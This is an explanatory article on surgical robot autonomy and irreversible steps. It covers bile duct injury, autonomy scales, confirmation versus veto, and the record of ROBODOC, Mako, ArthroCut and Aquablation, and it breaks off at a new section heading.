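# How Much Independent Authority an AI Should Take During Irreversible Physical Procedures

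## Levels of autonomy and irreversible steps in surgery

A surgical robot is a powered machine that holds or moves instruments during an operation. Most copy the hand movements of a surgeon at a console. A few do part of the work themselves, such as milling bone to fit an implant, after a surgeon has agreed to a plan. Engineers call the share of deciding and acting done by the machine its autonomy. Researchers are now building experimental robots in which a trained AI model does that share.

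How much autonomy a machine should have depends a good deal on how much harm its mistakes can do. A robot that points a camera the wrong way wastes a few seconds, but one that cuts the wrong duct can leave a patient ill for years. An *irreversible step* is an act whose physical effect nobody can undo during the procedure, or that can be undone only with serious harm to the patient. Examples include cutting a duct, milling bone, and delivering an electric shock to the heart. The practical question is whether a machine about to take such a step should wait for a person or go ahead alone.

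### Clipping and cutting a duct

The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. A short tube, the cystic duct, joins it to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. General surgeons in the United States remove between 750,000 and a million gallbladders a year, usually through small incisions with a camera, according to *Safe Cholecystectomy Multi-Society Practice Guideline* by Brunt, Deziel and colleagues. The surgeon clears fat and scar tissue from around the cystic duct and the artery beside it, closes each with small clips, and cuts them.

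The worst mistake at this point is to take the main bile duct for the cystic duct, then clip and cut it, which *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes as the typical major injury. *Biliary Complications Postlaparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Machado, 2011) cites an analysis that attributed 97% of injuries to a visual illusion and only 3% to a fault of technical skill. A steadier hand, human or robotic, would therefore prevent few of them. Large recent studies reviewed by Brunt and colleagues found major injuries in 0.15% to 0.36% of operations, and a rate of 0.3% means well over 2,000 injured patients a year in the United States.

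How much a surgeon can undo depends on how far the mistake has gone. Machado writes that if the surgeon has clipped the main duct but not cut it, removing the clip may be enough. A tear through part of the duct's wall needs fine stitches. A complete cut usually needs a reconstruction called a Roux-en-Y hepaticojejunostomy, in which a surgeon joins a loop of small bowel directly to the duct above the injury. In the classic version of the accident, the surgeon cuts the main duct, then encounters its upper part and cuts that too, so a length of duct is missing.

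The *commit point* is the last moment when the machine can stop without leaving the patient worse off. For a robot doing this step, it comes after the clip closes and before the scissors cut the duct, provided the clip has not damaged the duct.

Surgical societies place their own check earlier, before the surgeon clips or cuts anything. In *Strategies for Minimizing Bile Duct Injuries*, the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons tells surgeons to first secure a "critical view of safety", which has three criteria: the triangle between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the liver's edge is clear of fat and fibrous tissue; the lower third of the gallbladder is separated from the liver; and exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. The surgeon should then consider pausing briefly before clipping or cutting. Brunt and colleagues suggest the same pause on expert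 opinion alone, because they found no study that measured its effect on injuries. Checking before clipping would give a machine, like a surgeon, a second chance to notice an error before cutting, because a clip can be removed.

If surgeons never get a clear view, SAGES advises them to finish another way, such as leaving part of the gallbladder behind or draining it through a tube. *Navigating the Impossible Gallbladder* also treats abandoning the operation as an acceptable result. A robot that could only complete the task or report failure would not have these options.

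To stop safely, a surgical robot also needs a *safe state*, a condition it can enter by itself and in which harm does not grow while it waits. If the duct is intact and the instruments are still, a minute's wait does an anaesthetised patient little harm. But for bleeding near the duct, Machado advises pressing on the spot with blunt forceps for several minutes, because surgeons who panic and clip blindly cause further injuries. A robot already pressing on a bleeding vessel would do harm if it let go whenever it was in doubt. Its safe state there is to keep pressing, so no single "off" position is safe throughout the operation.

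### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

Few surgical acts are completely irreversible, so a more useful measure is how long a repair takes, what it costs and how much harm it does. A clip on the wrong duct is relatively easy to reverse, because a surgeon who notices it can remove it at once, often with no further treatment.

A divided main bile duct is much harder to reverse. Piriianu, Toma and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 studies, most of them retrospective, in *Management of Iatrogenic Bile-Duct Injury After Cholecystectomy, 1995–2025*. Reconstruction with a loop of bowel succeeded in 83.5% of patients, and the new connection later narrowed in 8.9%. Across all treatments, 22.7% of patients had complications and 2.9% died. Repairs within two weeks or after six weeks went better than those in between, so some patients wait more than a month for repair.

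The third case is tissue removal. Once a mill has removed bone or a water jet has removed part of the prostate, the surgeon cannot put it back and has to work with what remains.

The same cut can also be more or less reversible depending on where the operation takes place. Brunt and colleagues report a series in which repairs succeeded in 90.5% of cases when specialists did them and 20.9% when the original surgeon did. They warn that such comparisons may be biased, since specialist centres mostly see other surgeons' failed repairs, but specialists did better across the studies. Late discovery also adds to the harm. Machado cites a report in which surgeons who X-rayed the ducts during the operation recognised 81% of duct injuries at the time, compared with 45% for those who did not.

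Caution is needed when a step is permanent and there is a real chance that the machine has the wrong target. Permanence alone is not a reason to hold the machine back, because even the correct cut through the cystic duct is permanent, and that cut is the purpose of the operation.

### Six levels

The usual way to describe a robot's independence is a scale from 0 to 5. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed the scale in *Medical robotics* as a starting point for discussion, including about regulation, and took the idea from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Most of the examples below are theirs. The example of Mako, a joint-replacement robot, comes from *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues), and that of TSolution One, a bone-milling robot, comes from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024).

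| Level of autonomy | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | The machine follows the user's commands | A remote-controlled robot that scales down the surgeon's hand movements |
| 1: robot assistance | The machine guides or restrains the tool; the person has continuous control | Mako; software boundaries that keep a tool inside a permitted region |
| 2: task autonomy | A person starts a specific task and the machine carries it out | Sewing a running suture where the surgeon has indicated |
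| 3: conditional autonomy | The machine draws up a strategy; a person selects or approves it | TSolution One |
| 4: high autonomy | The machine makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operating under a senior surgeon |
| 5: full autonomy | The machine performs the whole operation with no human needed | A robotic surgeon, which Yang and colleagues placed in science fiction |

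Levels 1 and 2 differ in whether the surgeon's control is continuous or discrete. At Level 1 the surgeon guides the motion by hand from start to finish, while the robot adds a push or a limit. This is one form of *shared control*, in which person and machine shape the same motion at the same time. At Level 2 the surgeon decides where the suture goes, when to begin and whether to interrupt, and the machine moves by itself between those decisions. When an error develops at Level 1, the surgeon's hand is already guiding the motion, but at Level 2 the surgeon has to see the error, understand it and step in before the commit point.

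Some machines have a *hold-to-run control*, a pedal or switch that a person must keep pressed for the machine to continue. The surgeon can use it only to let the machine run or to stop it, not to guide where the tool moves. It protects the patient well if the surgeon walks away, but much less if the surgeon keeps a foot on the pedal while looking at something else.

At Level 3 the person's control shifts back to the plan. Yang and colleagues include two arrangements in this level: the human selects among several strategies, or approves one the machine has already selected. Comparing three plans shows a surgeon where they disagree, and so which parts are doubtful. A surgeon who approves a single plan has to find its faults without that help, and can agree without any effort. The SR'obot Mona Lisa, a prostate biopsy robot in the review by Lee and colleagues, is closer to the second arrangement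 because it proposes where to take samples and the doctor can alter the proposal.

Whatever form the approval takes, a surgeon who approves the plan is approving cuts that the machine will make later. How well that approval covers the actual cuts depends on whether the machine is automatic or autonomous, a distinction that Attanasio and colleagues draw. An automatic system behaves predictably, makes small corrections and fails if conditions change too much. An autonomous one can make large changes by replanning. When an automatic mill follows an approved plan, the surgeon has in effect approved the cut, but an autonomous robot that revises the plan halfway through may make a cut that no one has reviewed, unless it first requests approval for the change.

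### Who says yes, and to what

Two other schemes describe autonomy in more detail than a single number can. The first, a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body (IEC/TR 60601-4-1), divides a medical machine's autonomy into four functions. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists them as generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring. In the gallbladder operation, generating would mean proposing places for the clips, selecting would mean choosing one of them, and executing would mean closing the clips and the scissors. Monitoring would mean watching whether the tissue is still in the position on which the plan was based. A machine might do three of these and leave selection to the surgeon, or it might only monitor and call a halt, a role that has no obvious place on Yang's scale.

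*How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (Wang, Bai and Ren, 2026) uses the four functions to divide work between a surgeon and an AI model at Levels 2 to 3. The model would generate the detailed motions, monitor the tissue and carry out limited manoeuvres, and the surgeon could override it at any time. The surgeon would select the task, but the system could make small selections within pre-approved limits. The paper reports no experiment, and it leaves open the hardest question for irreversible steps, which is whether the exact position of a cut counts as a small selection. If the surgeon selects "divide the cystic duct", the system might choose where to cut, and a few millimetres can separate the right duct from the wrong one.

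The second scheme is much older. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten steps from fully manual to fully automatic control of remotely operated underwater vehicles. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft, restate the lower steps. At step 1 the human does everything, at step 2 the computer offers options, and at step 3 it also recommends one. At step 4 the computer selects an action, and the human decides whether to perform it. At step 5 the computer performs the action itself if the human approves. At step 6 it announces the action in time for the human to stop it, and otherwise proceeds. Above step 6, the computer acts first and the human learns of it afterwards, if at all.

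Steps 5 and 6 differ in a way that Yang's levels do not capture. *Confirmation* means the machine acts only after a person says yes, while a *veto* means it acts unless a person says no within a set time. With an attentive surgeon, the two may produce the same operation. But if the surgeon says nothing, perhaps because the anaesthetist has just asked a question, the machine cuts the duct under a veto and leaves it whole under confirmation. Where waiting does little harm and a wrong cut does a great deal, as with the duct, the machine should treat silence as a no. The case for a veto, or for no human step at all, is stronger where delay is itself dangerous, as when a heart has stopped pumping blood.

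Robots at the same level of autonomy can differ in whether the surgeon or the machine performs the irreversible step. Lee and colleagues put both Senhance and AquaBeam at Level 2. Senhance, a system for keyhole surgery in the abdomen, automates camera control, but the surgeon still makes each cut. With AquaBeam, a person decides on the treatment map, and a robotically controlled water jet then removes the prostate tissue.

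Dental robots show the same thing with the harm held constant, since all of them drill into the jaw. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* divides Level 2 robots into semi-active and active types. With a semi-active robot, the surgeon places the arm in the patient's mouth by hand before automated drilling begins, and so checks its position moments before it removes bone. An active robot moves itself to the site along a predefined path. Both types drill under supervision, but only the semi-active robot requires a person to act just before the commit point.

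### Humanoid robots in a pig operation

In July 2026 a team in California reported two gallbladder removals in live pigs using teleoperated humanoid robots. Each robot was about five feet tall and weighed 60 pounds. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes one operation in which a human surgeon assisted a robot and another in which two robots worked side by side. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) reports that the robots held tissue aside, dissected, and removed the organ.

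In the pig surgeries, surgeons controlled the humanoid robots' every movement from a console beside the table, as The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time* reported. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) nevertheless described the first operation as led by a humanoid robot. A robot's humanoid form is not evidence that it makes the decisions. On Yang's scale, these operations were at or very near Level 0, well below SRT-H, a 2025 laboratory system that clips and cuts pig tissue using motions chosen by a trained model.

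The case is also hard because a robot at Level 0 can still cause a wrong cut. The team had to recalibrate the robots several times during surgery. A robot that has drifted out of calibration may hold its instrument slightly away from where the surgeon intends, even when no software has made a decision. One of the senior surgeons, Shanglei Liu, said that such an operation is as precise as one with a conventional surgical robot. Two operations are too few to test that claim for an injury that human surgeons cause in about three of every thousand operations.

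UC San Diego says its team is still working to reduce delay for work over longer distances. Suppose the picture takes half a second to reach a distant surgeon and the command takes half a second to return. The surgeon could then prevent a cut only if the reason to stop arose at least a second before the blades would meet. A sensor on the robot could stop the blades later than that. This is an argument for letting even a remote-controlled robot refuse a cut by itself, but not start one. None of the six levels separates authority to stop from authority to cut.

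### How cleared robots spread over the levels

The most recent systematic count is still by Lee and colleagues, who screened 37,981 records from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases and identified 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and the end of 2023. Of these, 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review from August 2026, relies on the same figures and reports no Level 4 or 5 device in clinical use.

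These numbers count robot models and don't show how many operations each performs. The scale that Lee and colleagues use also starts at 1, so the large group at Level 1 includes purely remote-controlled machines such as the da Vinci, which Yang and colleagues would put at Level 0. Classifications also differ at the upper end. *Surgery 4.0* places robotic bone milling at Level 4 because the robot removes bone in a programmed sequence under supervision, while Lee and colleagues place TSolution One, which does that kind of work, at Level 3.

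AI plays a small part in these robots. The FDA submissions for two of the 49 described machine-learning features that helped match scans to the patient, steer the camera and take measurements. Makers advertised such features on three more. The submissions included clinical test data for all three Level 3 robots and three of the four Level 2 robots, but only 13 of the 42 Level 1 robots.

The seven robots above Level 1 differ in what they do to the patient. AquaBeam removes prostate tissue, TSolution One mills bone, and the ARTAS iX extracts hair follicles. The Mona Lisa positions a needle guide for biopsies. Senhance moves a camera, CorPath GRX helps to steer instruments through blood vessels, and TMINI, a handheld tool for knee surgery, corrects for movements of the surgeon's hand. AquaBeam has a lower level of autonomy than the Mona Lisa, although it removes far more tissue than a biopsy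 does. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the levels, writing that risk "is ultimately procedure-specific".

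## Robots that cut bone and prostate tissue from an approved plan

To replace a worn knee, a surgeon cuts the ends of the thigh bone and the shin bone so that an implant fits over them. The cuts are permanent, and an error of a few degrees changes the alignment of the leg. Surgeons usually try to keep the line from hip to ankle within 3° of straight. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) cites studies that associate this range with better results and longer-lasting implants.

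Several robots help surgeons cut bone, and they divide authority between surgeon and machine in different ways. Aquablation, which removes soft tissue to treat an enlarged prostate, divides it in another way.

| System | Who moves the cutting tool | What sets the limits of the cut | Control during the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mako | The surgeon, by hand | A boundary around the planned cut | The surgeon steers; the robot resists at the boundary |
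| ROBODOC and TSolution One | The robot | A plan based on a CT scan | The surgeon can stop the mill |
| ArthroCut (experimental) | The robot, with an AI model choosing each movement | Planned cutting planes | Software blocks some commands, such as cutting before aligning |
| Aquablation | The robot | A contour that the surgeon approves on ultrasound | The surgeon keeps a pedal pressed |

No trained AI model chooses where Mako or ROBODOC cuts, so their results are evidence about how to split control between a surgeon and a machine, not about how well an AI judges anatomy.

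### Virtual walls and shared control

Mako is a robotic arm that the surgeon holds and guides. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) says that the surgeon can move the tool freely until it reaches a "virtual fixture", a boundary that exists only in software, where the arm's motors push back.

Before the operation, the surgeon chooses the size and position of the implant on a three-dimensional model of the bone, and that choice determines which bone has to go. During the operation, the system tracks markers on the patient's bone and compares the position of the tool with the boundary many times a second. If the tool has gone a distance d past the boundary, a simple virtual wall pushes back with a force

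F = k × d

where k is the stiffness of the wall. Suppose k is 20 newtons per millimetre and the surgeon pushes with 30 newtons, about the weight of a three-kilogram bag. The tool then stops 1.5 mm beyond the boundary, where the two forces balance. A stiffer wall would give way less, but one that is too stiff makes the arm vibrate, because the computer always reacts to a position it measured slightly earlier. Engineers therefore have to put the boundary a little short of whatever they want to protect.

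A virtual wall is one kind of shared control. A more general kind blends two commands into one motion:

u = a × robot command + (1 − a) × human command

Here u is the velocity of the tool, and a is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. Suppose the surgeon pushes the tool forward at 4 mm per second near the edge of the planned cut, while the robot's command is to move back at 1 mm per second. If a is 0.75, then u is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 4 = 0.25 mm per second. The tool still moves forward, and in four seconds it cuts a millimetre of bone that it would not have cut under the robot's command alone. It stops only when a reaches 0.8. Mako's boundary behaves roughly like a blend in which a is zero inside the permitted region and rises steeply at the edge.

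Blending can also produce a motion that is worse than either command. For example, a surgeon might steer left at 2 mm per second to avoid a ligament straight ahead of the tool, while the robot steers right at the same speed. If both commands have equal weight, the sideways motions cancel and the tool continues into the ligament. When two commands conflict this sharply, the system should stop the tool instead of averaging them.

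Mako avoids much of this problem because its arm can resist a cut but does not start one. It removes bone only when the surgeon pushes the tool within the boundary. This works least well when the boundary is in the wrong place, because the arm would then resist a correct cut and allow a wrong one. The surgeon can still notice and stop, and Yip and Das report that the system allows changes to the plan during the operation.

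They also write that there is "little technological reason" for the surgeon to hold the tool, and attribute the design more to the FDA's approval process. That may be true of the cutting, because bone is rigid and a robot can follow a path through it very accurately. But a surgeon moving the tool is also likely to be watching what lies around the bone, and the record of robots that mill bone without a surgeon holding the tool suggests this matters.

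Keeping a hand on the tool introduces its own errors. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* classifies 19 of 45 adverse event reports about Mako as usability or human-factors problems, and only one as a failure of a protective measure. The reports do not give a rate because nobody knows how many operations took place without an adverse event report.

### Robots that mill alone

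ROBODOC, which surgeons first used in 1992, works much more like a factory milling machine. Its maker renamed it TSolution One in 2014. Liow and colleagues describe a knee operation with it at Singapore General Hospital:

1. The surgeon plans the operation on a CT scan in 15 to 20 minutes, choosing the implant and its position.
2. In the operating room, the surgeon opens the knee, places pins and movement monitors in the bone, and checks that the robot can reach the whole area.
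3. The team clamps the thigh bone and shin bone rigidly to the robot.
4. The surgeon touches landmarks on the bones with a probe, and the software matches them to the scan.
5. The surgeon starts the robot, which mills all the cuts while water cools the bone. The surgeon keeps an override button to stop it.

The surgeon approves the plan as a whole before step 5 and does not confirm each cut. After that, the surgeon can interrupt the robot but cannot change the plan. A surgeon who decides halfway through that the implant should sit two millimetres lower has to stop the robot and finish by hand. Liow and colleagues ask for future versions that would allow such changes.

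Within those limits the robot is very accurate. In a small Singapore trial, 31 patients had robotic knee surgery and 29 had conventional surgery. No robotic knee ended more than 3° out of line, compared with 19.4% of conventional knees. The level of the joint shifted by more than 5 mm in 3.2% of robotic knees and 20.6% of conventional ones. Short- and medium-term studies found no significant difference in how well the knees worked, although the robotic group in Singapore did better on a few quality-of-life measures after two years.

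A larger American trial of TSolution One, with 115 patients, had less perfect results, with 11.2% of legs ending more than 3° away from the plan. The trial had no control group. According to Veeva's *TSolution One® Total Knee Arthroplasty*, a listing of the trial's design, the investigators compared the robot with a malalignment rate of 32% from earlier literature and set a target of 16% or less. The robot met the target, but the 32% baseline favors the robot, since conventional surgery in Singapore produced a rate of 19.4%. Hackensack Meridian Health reports that the FDA cleared the robot for knees in October 2019.

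The investigators in the American trial judged safety by a list of adverse events they had drawn up in advance, and none of those events occurred. Such a list can miss unexpected complications. *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* (Nogalo, Meena and colleagues, 2022) mentions a study of 115 TSolution One patients in which the team left a metal tack in one patient's thigh bone.

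### Soft tissue and abandoned operations

TSolution One cannot tell one tissue from another, so if a tendon lies in the path of the mill, the surgeon has to hold it aside or stop the machine. Because the plan describes only bone, the tendon can be damaged even if the surgeon was right to approve the plan.

Nogalo and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of robotic knee replacement and found that injuries caused by the surgery were more common with active robots, which cut by themselves. The three studies that reported such injuries describe seven among 82 patients who had active robots and one among 111 patients who had a robot that the surgeon guides. Five of the seven came from a single 2007 study of 32 patients, and included fractures and a dislocated kneecap that the mill may not have caused. The guided robot was NAVIO, a handheld system, rather than Mako. The numbers fit the view that a robot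 working alone puts soft tissue at more risk, but they are too small to measure the difference.

Abandoned operations are better documented. The review found them only in studies of active robots, though some studies of guided robots may not have counted them. In one Korean series, surgeons abandoned the robot in 22 of 100 planned operations: two during planning, five after anaesthesia but before the first incision, five after opening the joint, and ten at the milling stage.

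Those ten are the most worrying, because the robot had begun to remove bone. A mill is easy to stop when it isn't touching bone, but the surgeon then has to finish the cuts with a saw, on bone that no longer has its original shape. At Singapore General Hospital the team abandoned the robot in 10% of cases, for reasons including a motor error and problems with the robot's reach. One of those patients ended up with the shin-bone part of the implant too far to the side, and needed another operation after 20 months. The stop button therefore gives less protection than it seems to, because after the first cut, stopping may be the best choice available and still leave the patient worse off than an operation done by hand from the start.

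### ROBODOC in Germany

Germany has by far the longest record of a robot, ROBODOC, cutting bone from an approved plan. *Robodoc* (Caetano da Rosa, 2007), a history of the machine, counts about 10,000 hip operations there between 1994 and 2004, including 4,931 at one accident hospital in Frankfurt. Sixty hospitals bought the robot, and most used it fewer than 100 times. The FDA had not approved ROBODOC at the time, but German law did not require clinical trials before this kind of machine went on sale.

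The surgeon removed the head of the thigh bone by hand, and the robot then milled a cavity for the implant's stem in about 20 minutes. The surgeon could watch on a monitor and interrupt the robot. Supporters expected the exact fit to help bone grow onto the implant and make it last longer.

*Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement* (Honl, Dierk and colleagues, 2003) reports a trial that randomly assigned 74 patients to ROBODOC and 80 to surgery by hand. Patients' legs differed in length by an average of 0.18 cm after robotic surgery and 0.96 cm after manual surgery, and the robotic group's implant stems sat straighter in the bone. But the system failed in 13 of the 74 robotic operations, and surgeons had to finish those by hand.

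The new hip later dislocated in 11 of the 61 patients whose robotic operation was completed, compared with 3 of 80 in the manual group. Eight of the 61 needed another operation because of repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp. Each time, surgeons found a torn tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the hip. Honl and colleagues believe the muscle damage caused the extra dislocations. After two years, the groups had similar scores for pain and function.

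Leaving out the 13 failed cases weakens the comparison because it changes the randomly assigned groups, but it probably does not explain the result. Even if none of those 13 patients had a dislocation, the robotic group's dislocation rate would be 11 in 74, or 15%, against 4% for manual surgery.

Other evidence is more favourable to the robot. Bach, Winter and colleagues (2002), in *No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty*, filmed 25 robotic-surgery patients and 25 conventional-surgery patients walking six months after their operations. They found no significant difference in the hip movement that the gluteus medius controls, but a study of that size could easily miss an injury that affects one patient in ten. The medical advisers of the German health insurers, in *Konsequenzen des Evidenzberichts und der Einzelfallbewertung der Methode Robodoc® für die Begutachtungspraxis*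 (2005), examined 44 malpractice complaints and found no complication specific to the robot. In the published studies, they found no proof of benefit and signs of higher complication rates. These findings are compatible, because a robot can cause the same injuries that surgeons cause by hand, but more often.

Caetano da Rosa notes that the robot also needed a larger opening in the body than a surgeon did, which meant a bigger wound and more bleeding. Some of the damage may therefore have come from the larger opening rather than the mill. In either case, a plan of the bone would not have shown the risk to the surgeon who approved it.

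In January 2003 the magazine *Der Spiegel* published a critical article about injured patients, and a year later no ROBODOC was in use in Germany. About 200 legal cases were pending in 2007. Caetano da Rosa thinks public protest was an important reason for the withdrawal and that the robot might otherwise have stayed in use. The withdrawal alone therefore does not show how often the robot harmed patients.

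Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, decided one patient's case in *VI ZR 323/04* (2006). The judges accepted that the implant was in exactly the right position, although the patient had a damaged nerve after the operation. An expert said that surgeons can overstretch this nerve while fitting the new hip socket, which they did by hand, so the mill may not have caused the damage. The court rejected the claim because doctors had warned the patient about nerve damage. But it also held that doctors who use a new method must tell patients that it may carry unknown risks, and that this patient's doctors had not done so.

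### ArthroCut

ROBODOC follows the same path whatever happens around it. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system that instead chooses its movements during the operation. It uses a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces commands for a robot. The team trained the openly available Qwen2.5-VL-32B model on recordings of 21 knee replacements that surgeons had performed with a commercial robot. The recordings contain 23,205 pairs of colour and depth images, along with the tracked positions of the bones and the tool.

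At each step the model receives the scan, the planned cutting planes, the latest images and positions, and its own previous command. It then produces a short text command to move, align or cut, with numerical settings for where and how. A separate filter blocks commands that break fixed rules, such as a command to cut before the model has completed a valid alignment.

The team tested the system on an artificial knee in seven runs of six cuts each. It counted a result as successful if the cut surfaces lay within 1.5 mm of the plan on average.

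| Cut | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| End of the thigh bone | 7 of 7 |
| Front of the thigh bone | 7 of 7 |
| Back of the thigh bone | 7 of 7 |
| Front bevel | 7 of 7 |
| Back bevel | 4 of 7 |
| Top of the shin bone | 4 of 7 |

Lu and colleagues put first the average success rate over the six cuts, 86%, but a patient needs all six to succeed. Two of the cuts succeeded in only four of the seven runs each, so the number of runs in which all six succeeded must be between one and four. The average deviation can also be small despite a deep gouge in one spot if the rest of the surface is accurate.

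The result most relevant to approval comes from a test in which Lu and colleagues removed parts of the system's input. With neither the scan information nor live tracking, the success rate was 5%. Adding only the scan information raised it to 12%, while adding only live tracking raised it to 68%. On this bench, the learned system depended far more on live data about the bone's position than on the plan. That dependence also makes it vulnerable to tracking faults. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the system is sensitive to sensor drift and temporary loss of the tracking markers, and that the bench had no blood or soft tissue.

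The model takes about 0.3 seconds to compute each command. A tool moving at 5 mm per second would travel 1.5 mm in that time, which is the whole tolerance. A simpler monitor that can react faster should therefore stop the tool in an emergency, rather than the model.

With ArthroCut, a surgeon's approval would fix the planes of the cuts, but the model decides the tool's path. A reasonable design would combine the two older approaches by making the approved planes a virtual wall that the model cannot move and letting the model choose its movements inside it. ArthroCut's filter partly does this, since it checks commands against the plan and the current state before the robot acts on them.

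### Aquablation

In many older men, the prostate grows and squeezes the urethra, the tube that carries urine out of the bladder. In the standard operation, transurethral resection, a surgeon passes an instrument up the urethra and shaves away tissue with a hot wire loop. In Aquablation, the AquaBeam robot removes the tissue with a jet of salt water instead.

Engineers at Imperial College London developed Probot in 1991. It cut cone-shaped pieces out of the prostate by itself while the surgeon held an emergency stop switch. Yip and Das report that surgeons felt uneasy in such a passive role. The college then developed Acrobot, a bone-cutting robot that the surgeon moved by hand within a safe region, much like the later Mako.

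In Aquablation, an ultrasound probe in the rectum shows the prostate, and the surgeon marks on the image how deep and wide the water jet should cut, leaving out the muscle that controls urination and the tissue near the ejaculatory ducts. The robot then moves the jet along this contour while the surgeon presses a pedal and watches the ultrasound. The pedal is a hold-to-run control, so the jet stops when the surgeon lifts their foot. A machine with only an emergency switch would keep cutting unless the surgeon pressed it.

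The main evidence is WATER, a double-blind randomised trial that Peter Gilling and colleagues published in 2018. It compared robotic Aquablation with transurethral resection in 181 men. After six months, Aquablation had relieved symptoms at least as well as resection, with improvements of 16.9 and 15.1 points respectively on a 35-point scale. Complications counted in the trial's safety measure occurred in 26% of men after Aquablation and 42% after resection. Among sexually active men, 10% lost the ability to ejaculate after Aquablation and 36% after resection. Cutting took 4 minutes with Aquablation and 27 with resection, but the whole operation took about as long in both groups because of setup and planning.

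These results support approving a plan in advance more strongly than the ROBODOC results do. The contour let surgeons choose which tissue to protect before cutting, and the lower rate of ejaculation problems would be expected if the jet stayed within the contour. The trial did not test the pedal or the approval step separately, so it cannot show how much either contributed.

Bleeding was a weak point because a jet of water, unlike a hot wire, does not seal blood vessels as it cuts. WATER II, which had no control group, studied 101 men with much larger prostates. Ten had bleeding complications before leaving hospital, and six of them needed a transfusion. Surgeons had relied on pressure from a balloon catheter to stop the bleeding, but many later began to seal vessels at the neck of the bladder with heat after the jet had finished. Dean Elterman and colleagues reported in 2021 that 0.8% of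 2,089 men needed a transfusion when surgeons did this. The two groups of patients differed, so the added step may not explain all of the improvement. Still, surgeons reduced the harm by changing what they did after the cut rather than by drawing a better contour.

Newer versions use AI for planning. The FDA cleared HYDROS, a system from Aquablation's maker PROCEPT BioRobotics, in August 2024. Its software identifies parts of the anatomy on the ultrasound image and proposes a treatment plan, which the surgeon can change. This may make planning faster and more consistent between hospitals. It also means the surgeon checks the contour instead of drawing it, and a surgeon can approve a line around the muscle without first finding the muscle. Trials should therefore measure the *catch rate*, the share of wrong proposals that surgeons reject. Comparing only treatment outcomes would not reveal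 it, because serious planning errors may be rare.

### When one approval is enough

The case for a single approval is that the surgeon has already made the important decision. If the plan is right and the robot follows it exactly, asking again before each cut would interrupt and slow the procedure without changing anything. Repeated questions might also make surgeons less attentive. The argument is sound as long as the anatomy stays where the plan shows it and the plan includes everything the tool might touch.

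Bone does not always meet the first condition, although Yip and Das write that its stiffness lets surgeons match a plan to the patient "without fail and without loss of accuracy". *Mid-to Long-Term Survival of Total Knee Arthroplasty in Hemophilic Arthropathy* describes patients whose joints were badly deformed by repeated bleeding. Surgeons abandoned the robot in ten of these operations, six because the bone no longer had the landmarks the software needed and four because the tendon below the kneecap got in the way of the mill.

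Matching the plan to the patient is called registration. The surgeon touches a set of points on the bone, and the software looks for the rotation R and the shift t that best carry the same points from the scan to their measured positions:

position in the room = R × position in the scan + t

The software can report how well the touched points fit the scan, but the error where the robot will cut can be different. A 1° rotation error shifts a point 50 mm from the centre of rotation by about 0.9 mm, and the shift grows in proportion to the distance. Such errors are more likely when the touched points lie close together. A surgeon can check the registration by touching a landmark that the software did not use and seeing whether it appears in the right place on the scan. This check should come immediately before the first cut, because if the registration is wrong, the robot will cut in the wrong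 place even when it follows the approved plan precisely.

A registration that was right at the start can also become wrong. ROBODOC therefore clamps the leg and stops if the bone moves. TSolution One also sounds an alarm, according to *Advanced surgical tool*. CyberKnife, a robot that treats tumours with radiation, instead takes X-ray images during treatment and adjusts its aim as the patient breathes. Following the movement works well when it is regular and the system can measure it. If a clamp has slipped, stopping is safer, because the system may no longer be able to measure how far the bone has moved.

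After such a stop, the surgeon has to register the bone again before the mill can continue. This is in effect a second approval, required only when something has changed. But *Evidence for robots* cites a series of ROBODOC hip operations in which 9.3% had technical complications, including stops that required the surgeon to register the bone again. A monitor that reacts to every tremor would make the operation longer and could teach the team to restart the robot without checking why it stopped.

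Movement monitors do not check the second condition, that the plan includes everything the tool might touch. A sensor fixed to the thigh bone cannot detect that a tendon has slid in front of the mill or that the surgeon chose the wrong implant. To protect the tendon, a robot would need a camera or force sensor that recognises soft tissue, or a surgeon who watches the tool throughout. Only a better check of the plan would help prevent the use of the wrong implant.

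The prostate is more difficult to work on than bone in both respects. It is soft and can shift as the instruments press on it, and its shape changes as the jet removes tissue. Live ultrasound shows the surgeon some of these changes, and the surgeon can stop the jet by lifting a foot from the pedal. In WATER II, about two thirds of the men needed more than one pass of the jet, and the surgeon could look again and adjust the contour before each new pass.

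A knee replacement consists of six cuts, and a short check before each one would let the surgeon confirm that the registration still holds and that no tendon is in the way. If each check took ten seconds, all six would add a minute to an operation that lasts about an hour and a half. Most of the checks would find nothing if the tendon were healthy and the leg firmly clamped. They would be most useful in deformed joints, after any movement of the leg, and before cuts close to soft tissue, which is where the cases above went wrong.

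## Experimental robots that clip, cut and sew soft tissue on their own

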